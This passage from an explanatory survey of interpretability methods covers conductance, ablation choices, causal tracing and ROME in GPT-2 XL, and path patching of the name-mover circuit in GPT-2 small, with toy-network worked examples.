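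Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (dh/dα) dα

A program can therefore move from the baseline to the input in small steps. At each step it multiplies the slope of the output with respect to the unit by the change in the unit's activation, and adds the product to a running total. If the input affects the output only through one layer, the conductances of that layer's units sum to F(x) − F(x′).

In the example network, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), h1 and h2 each rise from 0 to 1 and have a slope of 1, so each has a conductance of 1. The unit h3 rises from 0 to 1 in the second half of the path and has a slope of −1, so its conductance is −1. The following table splits these scores by input.

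| | h1 | h2 | h3 | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conductance | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

An input map contains only the last column. Lundstrom and colleagues similarly start with a chosen region of an integrated-gradients map and find the units responsible for it.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores with the effect of switching units off. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they took the ten channels that a score ranked highest in an Inception network, switched them off one at a time, and recorded the drop in the class score. They also compared the scores on 100 sentences in a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the correlation between each score and the drop.

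| Score | Image classifier | Review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Influence has the wrong sign on reviews because it omits the input values, which in that network were mostly negative.

Conductance did well, but gradient times activation did better. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this an artefact because switching off one unit at a time is much like computing a gradient. That explains the result, but gradient times activation is still the more useful score for predicting the effect of removing a single unit.

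Their other evidence favours conductance more clearly. They trained simple classifiers on a few channels chosen by each score. With five channels, average accuracy over four tasks was 68.9% for conductance, 56.9% for gradient times activation, 48.5% for influence and 46.5% for activation. With 20 channels, conductance led gradient times activation by only 87.8% to 84.4%. Switching off an average of 3.7 high-conductance channels, out of 5,484, was enough to change the predicted label. Switching off the ten channels with the highest influence scores changed it for only five of the 100 photographs.

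Leino and colleagues reject the requirement that scores add up to the change in output. They distinguish attribution, which divides up an output, from influence, which measures how sensitive the output is, and they see no reason why sensitivities should add up to a fixed total. They also object that the path used by integrated gradients may pass through inputs unlike the data. One example is a path that fades from a black image into a photograph.

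### Decomposing contributions in ResNet-50

The scores so far treat each unit separately. CODEC, short for contribution decomposition, is a method by Melander and colleagues for finding groups of channels that act together. They applied it to ResNet-50 as follows:

1. Run 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the network. For each one, compute every hidden unit's contribution to the highest class score, using integrated gradients at the hidden layer with 10 steps. The formula is the same as for conductance.
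2. Add up the contributions at all positions within each channel, and keep the positive part.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the resulting table of channels and images from recurring patterns, called modes. A mode is a set of channel weights, and its loading on a photograph is the strength with which it appears there. The training favours solutions in which few modes are active at once.
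4. For a given class, find the mode whose loadings correlate best with the class label.
5. Switch off the channels with the largest weights in that mode (ablation), or keep only those channels (preservation), and measure accuracy on the chosen class and on others.

The reconstruction was accurate, with an average R² of 0.85 across layers, where 1 would be perfect. Melander and colleagues ran the same procedure on activations for comparison and got an R² of 0.84.

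Switching off 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the class "black widow" and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise little besides black widows. Across ImageNet's classes, removing a class took fewer channels when the modes were found from contributions than when they were found from activations. Ablation became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network. The method also worked for dogs as a group, although ImageNet labels only the individual breeds.

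Contribution modes also correlated better with the classes than activation modes, especially in the middle layers. Some of this advantage comes from how contributions are defined. A contribution depends on the slope of the winning class's score, so it carries information about the prediction even in early layers, where the activations may not. The ablations are a fairer comparison because they measure accuracy after the channels are switched off, regardless of how they were chosen.

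Results were weaker on ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks. Melander and colleagues treated its tokens as positions and its hidden dimensions as channels, but noted that this may not suit a transformer. Switching off all the feed-forward neurons or all the attention in one block lowered performance by only about 10%, because the residual stream carries information past them. Choosing units by contribution still worked better than choosing them by activation, but neither method removed a class as cleanly as in ResNet-50.

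One transformer result shows the risk of relying on correlation. In the residual stream, activation modes correlated with the classes more closely than contribution modes did. Yet in the deeper half of the network, switching off a class's activation mode harmed other classes more than it harmed that class. Each measurement used only six trials of ten classes, with ten photographs per class.

### Whether a contribution is a causal effect

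Melander and colleagues describe a unit's contribution as "a direct causal measure". This is partly justified. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) explains that a gradient describes the counterfactual effect of a small change, and conductance adds up the effects of many such changes between the baseline and the input. But the calculation never sets a unit to a new value and runs the rest of the network. It gives the unit's share of the total change in output, which may differ from how much the output would drop without the unit.

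A rearranged version of the example network makes the difference visible. Let h1 and h2 copy the inputs as before, but feed them into a second hidden layer with a single unit k:

k = ReLU(1 − h1 − h2)

y = 1 − k

For non-negative inputs, this is the same function as the original. At (1, 1), the slope of y with respect to h1 is 1 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, so h1 has a conductance of 0.5, as does h2. Switching off either one alone leaves y at 1, but switching off both lowers it to 0. In the original network, h1 has a conductance of 1, and switching it off lowers y by 1. The conductance equals the drop in y there because nothing nonlinear comes after h1.

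Shrikumar and colleagues note that the scores in a layer sum to the effect of returning all its units to their baseline values, but that this does not hold when only some of the units are reset. They measured the gap in a network that classifies handwritten digits, using a black image as the baseline. They reset the 10% of units furthest from their baseline values and compared the change in output with the sum of those units' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the gradient times the unit's difference from baseline, so conductance's averaging along the path brought no benefit. DeepLIFT, a backtracking rule, had an error of 145.7.

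The causal evidence in the ResNet-50 study therefore comes from step 5 of the procedure, where Melander and colleagues removed or preserved channels and counted the errors. They used the contributions to help choose which channels to test.

### Pruning until only the output is left

Another way to select units is to remove as many as possible while keeping the output the same, on the assumption that the remaining units are responsible for it. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) shows that this assumption can fail. Removing an active unit may turn on another unit that it had been keeping below zero. In the rearranged network at (1, 1), for example, k is 0, but removing h1 and h2 raises it to 1. A heavily pruned network may therefore produce the right output through units that were inactive when the full network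 processed the image.

To show how far this can go, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately flawed algorithm that repeatedly removes the active unit with the smallest estimated effect and never removes an inactive one. They ran it with VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs until 10% of the units were left. About 69% of the remaining units had been inactive before any were removed.

Distillation guided routing, a published method, was less extreme. It attaches an adjustable gate to each unit and closes as many gates as it can while preserving the output. When all gates started at 1, about 8% of the units in the top tenth had originally been inactive. When the gates started at random values, the selection moved further from the originally active units.

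Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing units by contribution instead. They measure contribution by either the magnitude of activation times gradient or integrated gradients, with the activations increasing from zero. In one test they restricted the network to 2% of its units, chosen for a photograph of figs, and generated an image that maximised the response. Figs appeared in the image when the units were chosen by contribution, but most of the pruning methods produced an image that looked like noise.

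Both of their scores multiply by the activation, so neither can select an inactive unit, even when the output depends on that unit being off. Khakzar and colleagues justify the multiplication by treating an activation of zero as the absence of a feature, which they consider a better baseline for a ReLU unit than black is for a pixel. At (1, 1), however, y is 1 because k is off, and setting k to 1 would lower y to 0. Their scores for k are 0, whereas conductance from the input (0, 0), where k is 1, gives it the full credit of 1. A scene classifier might similarly rely on the absence of snow to recognise a beach.

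### States that no input produces

Switching off a unit raises a separate difficulty. In the original example network, masking x1 and switching off h1 both set h1 to 0 but lead to different outputs.

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 masked with 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h1 set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Masking x1 also turns off h3, which depends on x1 directly. Setting h1 to 0 instead leaves h2 and h3 at 1, and no input can produce that combination. h1 is 0 only when x1 is 0 or less, and h2 is 1 only when x2 is 1, so x1 + x2 − 1 is at most 0 and h3 must be 0.

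A state like this is off-distribution, meaning it is outside the range of states the network reaches on real inputs. The result y = 0 still correctly shows that h1 adds 1 to the output while h3 is on, but it would be a poor guide to what the network does when the first input is missing.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose the activations of two units, plotted against each other for all real inputs, fill a disc of radius r around the origin. One input gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Copying the first unit's value from the first run into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. With enough copying, the same happens for nearly any region except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also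 found measurable departures from the natural range with three common intervention methods in language models.

Some departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates pathways that are inactive on real inputs, perhaps producing the expected output that way. They add that the harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

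### Zero, the mean or a value from another input

Researchers usually replace a unit's activation with zero, its mean over a dataset, or its value on another input chosen at random, which they call resampling. The table compares these replacements for h1 when each input is 0 or 1 equally often. The last column is the squared difference from the original output, averaged over the four possible inputs.

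| Replacement for h1 | y at (1, 1) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Resampled value | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |

None of them reliably avoids the problem. Using the mean sets the hidden units to (0.5, 1, 1), but an input that gave h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 1 would give h3 = 0.5. Resampling gives h1 a value it actually takes on some input, but half the time that value is 0, which produces the same state as zero ablation.

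Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two reasons why performance falls when a unit's activation is replaced. The first, deletion, is the loss of the information the activation carried about the input, and only this part of the fall measures the unit's importance. The second, spoofing, is the effect of false information in the replacement, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put later layers into states that did not occur in training.

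To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with whichever constant gives the lowest average loss. No replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower average loss, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses of the constants it might take, and an average is never below the smallest value in it. For h1 in the example, with squared error as the loss, the best constant is the mean.

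The choice of ablation method strongly affects the measured loss. Li and Janson measured attention heads and feed-forward blocks in the language model GPT-2 small, on sentences that end with one of two names. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. They attribute all of the excess loss under the other methods to spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zero ablation too aggressive, because more components had to be kept to preserve performance.

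However, optimal ablation can miss a unit that the network depends on. If a unit has the same value on every input in the task, the best constant is that value, so the unit appears unimportant even if the network would fail without it. Zero ablation would reveal this dependence. It is therefore suited to testing whether the network needs the unit at all, while mean ablation, optimal ablation and resampling are better for testing whether the network needs the information the unit provides about a particular input.

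ReLU units in an image classifier often output zero anyway, so zero is also less unusual for them than for a transformer's attention heads. Setting 20 units to zero at once could still have inflated the effects that Bau and colleagues measured. But if it had badly disturbed the later layers, accuracy on the other 364 scene classes should have collapsed too, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The same check can't be used for the test in which they kept 20 units and removed 492, because removing that many would ruin the other classes even if the later layers were working normally.

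## Corrupting a prompt and restoring internal states in GPT-2 XL

Causal tracing combines masking, which changes a network's input, with ablation, which changes a unit inside it. Researchers corrupt the input until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore one internal state from the uncorrupted run and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where the language model GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

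### Direct and indirect effects

Causal tracing is a form of causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, from the part that does not. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They explain it with an example from Judea Pearl, in which a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug affects the disease indirectly through the aspirin and directly through everything else.

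In their experiments, Vig and colleagues changed a word in the prompt, and the mediators were neurons and attention heads. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They define three effects of such a change:

- Total effect: the change in the output when the word changes and the whole network responds.
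- Direct effect: the change in the output when the word changes but the mediator keeps its original value.
- Indirect effect: the change in the output when the word stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had with the new word.

Here, "total effect" means the result of changing the input, whereas McGrath and colleagues used it for the result of changing a unit. Vig and colleagues found that, on one set of sentences, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had as large an indirect effect as intervening on all of them.

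### The three runs

GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. After each layer, every token has a state, which is the current value of its residual stream. Each layer adds two vectors to the state:

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the state of token i after layer l. The vector a comes from attention, and m comes from the feed-forward block, or MLP. The model reads its prediction from the last token's state after the last layer. A prompt of ten tokens therefore has 480 states to test, and causal tracing tests them as follows:

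1. Clean run: give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and record every state and the probability of the correct next word, "Seattle".
2. Corrupted run: add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the standard deviation of such vectors.
3. Restored run: start from the noisy subject again, but replace the state at one chosen token and layer with its clean value. Let the later layers run normally.
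4. Repeat this for every state, and repeat the whole procedure with ten samples of noise.

If P is the probability of the correct word, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Researchers call the general technique of copying an activation from one run into another activation patching.

### Where restoring a state helped

Meng and colleagues used 1,000 prompts that the model had completed correctly. The correct word had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

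Restoring a single state had a large average effect in two places: the last token of the prompt in the final layers, and the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising because the model's output is computed from the last token's final state. At the subject's last token, the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15, almost half of the total effect. The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% at this peak, which would make the effect about 6.5 points, or roughly a third of the total.

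An average can hide differences between facts. When Meng and colleagues chose the most effective layer for each prompt separately, restoring one state at the last subject token raised the probability to an average of 19.5%. Some of that gain must come from picking the largest of many values, but the best location also varied between facts. For "Windows Media Player", the important token was "Windows", and the model's recall of where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters did not depend on "Electric".

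### Separating MLP layers from attention layers

The state at layer 15 is the sum of everything earlier layers added, so restoring it does not show whether the MLPs or the attention layers supplied the information. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the average effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 points for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

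Meng and colleagues then restored a state as before, but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so that the restored information could not pass through the MLPs. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. This pattern did not appear when they froze the attention outputs instead. They concluded that the middle-layer MLPs take in the subject's name and add facts about the subject to the state, and that attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt.

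*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two sites in all four models it tested, although the effects were more spread out in masked diffusion models, which can fill in blanks in any order.

The evidence against a role for attention is weaker. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models. Most GPT and Llama models fitted the original account, but in Qwen models restoring early attention layers also had a large effect. The freezing test failed to detect this. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, freezing the attention layers that had seemed most important removed only 8% of the effect, while freezing the corresponding MLPs removed 84%. Yet setting the outputs of early attention layers to zero substantially reduced the share of the model's top 50 words that were related to the subject.

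Choe and colleagues suggest that information can bypass a frozen attention layer. Their zeroing test is vulnerable to the spoofing that Li and Janson described, so it is also inconclusive. In GPT-2 XL, Choe and colleagues found that freezing the attention layers they selected removed 31% of the effect, compared with 70% for MLPs. That still favours the MLPs, but gives attention a larger role than the original test did.

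### Sufficient and necessary states

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that restoring a clean value tests whether that value is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. To test whether it is necessary, a researcher copies the corrupted value into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks.

The table gives the results of both tests for the example network and for the rearranged network from the discussion of conductance, in which h1 and h2 feed a second layer, k = ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), and y = 1 − k. In both networks, the clean input is (1, 1), which gives y = 1, and the corrupted input is (0, 0), which gives y = 0.

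| Network | Unit | y after restoring the unit in the corrupted run | y after corrupting the unit in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | h1 | 1 | 0 |
| Original | h2 | 1 | 0 |
| Original | h3 | −1 | 2 |
| Rearranged | h1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rearranged | h2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rearranged | k | 1 | 0 |

In the original network, restoring either h1 or h2 alone returns y to 1. Each has an indirect effect equal to the total effect, so sufficiency for restoration does not identify a unique location. A researcher who tested only h1 might wrongly conclude that the answer was stored only there.

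The rearranged network behaves like what Heimersheim and Nanda call an OR gate. Either h1 or h2 is enough to produce the behaviour, so restoring one works and corrupting only one has no effect. An AND gate needs both units, so restoring only one has no effect and corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda compare OR gates to backup components in real models, such as the later layers that compensated for an ablated layer in McGrath and colleagues' experiments.

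In the original network, h1 is sufficient on its own, yet h2 is necessary. Both results can hold because h3 differs between the two tests. The sufficiency test uses the corrupted run, where h3 is 0, and the necessity test uses the clean run, where h3 is 1 and cancels one of the other two units.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a restored value may also be inconsistent with the activations around it. Restoring both h1 and h2 while h3 stays at 0 gives y = 2, which is higher than in either run, and no input produces that combination of activations.

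### Swapping the subject instead of adding noise

Meng and colleagues checked that their results did not depend on the exact noise. They tried a uniform distribution and noise matched to the statistics of real token vectors, and they also corrupted the token after the subject. The pattern stayed much the same, as long as the noise was strong enough to damage the prediction.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise to the subject with swapping it for a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". They used 145 pairs of prompts for the swaps in GPT-2 XL. Restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a barely noticeable one with swapped subjects. The peak was two to five times higher with noise across different numbers of restored layers.

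One possible reason is that noise puts the model into states it never reached in training. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence of this in GPT-2 small, on sentences that should end with one of two names. Certain attention heads normally give the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. With noise, the two names received 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads repaired the prediction fully after a swap but only about halfway after noise.

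The two corruptions also test different things. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Noise removes nearly everything about the subject, including that it is a landmark, whereas a swap changes which landmark it is. A weaker peak after a swap could therefore mean that the middle MLPs contribute partly by identifying the kind of subject. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results with noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper peak.

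### Measuring the recovery

Meng and colleagues measured recovery by the probability of the correct word. A common alternative is the logit difference, the correct word's logit minus that of a chosen wrong word. Logits are the scores the model converts into probabilities.

The conversion from logits to probabilities is far from linear. If the other logits stay the same, adding 2 to the correct word's logit raises its probability from 1% to about 7%, but from 30% to about 76%. The same contribution therefore looks much larger in probability when the model is already fairly confident.

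This affects the claim that recall happens at the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLPs at that token and divided the sum by the effects at the middle tokens of the subject's name.

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and logit difference, the last subject token had less effect than the middle ones.

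Measuring probability can also hide units that make the correct answer less likely. If corruption has already reduced the answer's probability to 3%, restoring a unit can lower it by at most 3 points. In the example network, we can see h3's negative effect only because y can fall below 0. Logit difference avoids this problem, but a patch that merely damages the model may lower the wrong word's logit and look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference on balance but recommend comparing several measures. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) traces with logit difference, for example between "Virginia" and "Milan" as the location of a Virginia road.

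Restoring several layers together also sharpened the peak. Using noise to corrupt the prompt and probability as the metric, Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLPs and found peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. The layers may work together, so the peak measures the effect of the whole window rather than that of the layer at its centre.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

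Meng and colleagues also tested their account by changing facts. They treated the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that returns a value v when given a key k. The key represents the subject, and they choose the value so that the model gives a new answer. Their method, ROME, replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer receives on ordinary text, and using it helps the edit disturb other associations as little as possible. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the layer returns the new value.

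On 7,500 false statements, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one almost every time, and for 96.4% of paraphrases. It still gave the true answer the higher probability for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at layer 18, at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation of their tracing results, which had identified the same region.

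That comparison uses averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing a particular fact predicts where an edit to that fact will succeed. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, gets right. For each edit, they divided the rise in the false answer's probability by the largest rise possible.

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

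These figures need careful interpretation because the edits nearly always worked, which left little variation in success for tracing to predict. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of success and with other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It helped most when the edit had to make the model produce the right answer from a noisy subject, which is almost what tracing does.

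Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that editing one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. That conjecture fits this result better than the idea that each fact has its own layer.

The tracing results still support the claim that, in GPT-2 XL and with the noise used, states at the last subject token carry much of the information needed to recover a fact, and that the middle MLPs help produce it. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing revealed this role, and ROME does change facts in the model. But a peak in a trace does not identify the layer where a fact is stored, or the best layer to edit.

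Rewording a prompt can also move the peak. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the sentence. Some researchers still choose layers by tracing, but they average the traces and select several neighbouring layers, as *Moir* (2026) does with 100 prompts. *Moir* also reports that the peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after training to follow instructions.

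### How much exact effects vary between inputs

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for the connections between components of GPT-2 small as the model completed sentences with one of two names. For each input, they copied the corrupted value of one connection into the clean run and calculated the exact change in the output. They computed each connection's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its effect across inputs divided by the size of its mean effect.

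The coefficient was often about 0.5, so a connection with an average effect of 1 would typically differ from that average by about 0.5 on a given input. The connection's contribution varies between sentences even though they all pose the same task. This variation is not measurement error, because each effect is exact for its own pair of prompts.

An average can still be precise: with a coefficient of variation of 0.5 and 1,000 independent inputs, its standard error is only about 1.6% of the mean. But the average still poorly predicts the value for any one sentence. The exact calculation also took so much computation that Méloux and colleagues did it only for this model and task.

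Gradient estimates of the same effects varied more, with coefficients above 1. Méloux and colleagues used such estimates to select circuits, sets of connections that supposedly carry out a task, and repeated the selection on random resamples of the data. Across three models and three tasks, an average of 56% of the connections found in either of two circuits were in both. When they corrupted prompts with noise in GPT-2 small, the amount of noise also affected which connections they found, and the overlap between circuits was least consistent at an amplitude of about 0.2.

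## Working back from the output in GPT-2 small, and gradient estimates of interventions

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the sentences with two names that several of these studies used. It looks for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete them. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backward, as CNN Fixations does in an image classifier. But they intervened on the model and measured the result, whereas CNN Fixations chooses each step by multiplying weights by activations.

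### Path patching

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

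Each prompt has a counterpart with the same grammar and three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence singles out one answer.

Path patching uses such a pair to measure how much one head, the sender, matters through its direct connection to a chosen receiver. The receiver is either the final state of the residual stream or an input to a later head. The procedure is:

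1. Run both prompts and record the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output replaced by its value on the counterpart and all other heads held at their original outputs. Recompute the MLPs, and record the value that would reach the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt a last time with the receiver set to that recorded value. Let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

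Keeping the other heads fixed in step 2 excludes any route through a third head, although routes through MLPs remain. Wang and colleagues did this for every head, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They then used the heads with the largest effects as the receivers in the next round.

### The heads in the circuit

In the first round, the receiver was the final state at the last token. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero) caused a large drop in the logit difference. These "name movers" place an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked the copying by applying each head's weights directly to the state at a name's token. The same name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10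 raised the logit difference, because these heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model avoid being confidently wrong.

Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". The receiver was the name movers' query, the vector at the last token that determines which earlier tokens a head attends to. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a significant effect. When all four were patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so these heads normally keep attention away from the subject of the sentence. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads.

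S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", so the third round traced what they copy from there. Of the four heads that mattered, two attend from the second "John" to the first, and two are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John". If A was followed by B earlier in the text, induction heads usually raise the score of B when A appears again. A fourth round found two heads that give the induction heads information about the preceding token.

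| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Affect the answer mainly when the name movers are missing |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
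| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition by another route |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark each token with the one before it |

The table lists 26 heads, while the conference version of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

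The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the position where "John" first occurs. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by replacing the heads' outputs with those from prompts in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name. Reversing the name signal alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position signal alone lowered it to −0.99. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The heads therefore steer the name movers mainly through the position signal.

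If the procedure depends on detecting a repeated name, mentioning Mary twice should cause mistakes. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7% without it. The rate was only 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John, so the extra length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the paper's analysis had not covered.

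### Faithfulness and completeness

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. It contains only 1.1% of the pairs of a head and a token position. However, all the MLPs stayed in place, so the 87% measures what the chosen heads can do together with all the MLPs. The model cannot do the task at all if every MLP after the first is knocked out.

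High faithfulness doesn't mean that the circuit is the whole mechanism. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers was about as faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing a set of heads K should affect the circuit C and the full model M equally:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

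F is the average logit difference. The score was small when heads were removed at random or a whole class was removed. But a search for the worst set, adding heads one at a time, found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and mostly had no obvious interpretation. The circuit describes the intact model's behavior on these sentences well, but it is a poor guide to how the model behaves when heads are removed.

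### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the main reason for this while checking that they had found all the name movers. They knocked out all three known name movers at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads had taken over the name movers' role. The negative name movers had also become less negative, and one of them, 10.7, now raised the logit difference.

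They labelled eight of the newly important heads backup name movers, using an arbitrary threshold of a 2% effect. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

Path patching had detected the name movers in the first place because it holds the other heads still, which prevents the backups from responding.

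The rearranged example network, with k = ReLU(1 − h1 − h2) and y = 1 − k, has a simpler form of redundancy. With (1, 1) as the original input and (0, 0) as the counterpart, the first round of path patching correctly finds k. The second round misses both h1 and h2, the units that keep k at zero, because corrupting only one of them leaves k unchanged. Unlike h2, GPT-2's backup heads change their own behaviour after the damage, but testing units one at a time has the same difficulty with both.

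Wang and colleagues suggested that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout cannot be the full explanation, because McGrath and colleagues later found compensation in a language model trained without it. Their experiments also showed that the effect is not limited to name movers or to this task.

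### Attribution patching

Exact patching requires running the model at least once for every unit tested. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, one of the smallest language models still used in research. To avoid running the model so many times, Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every intervention from one gradient.

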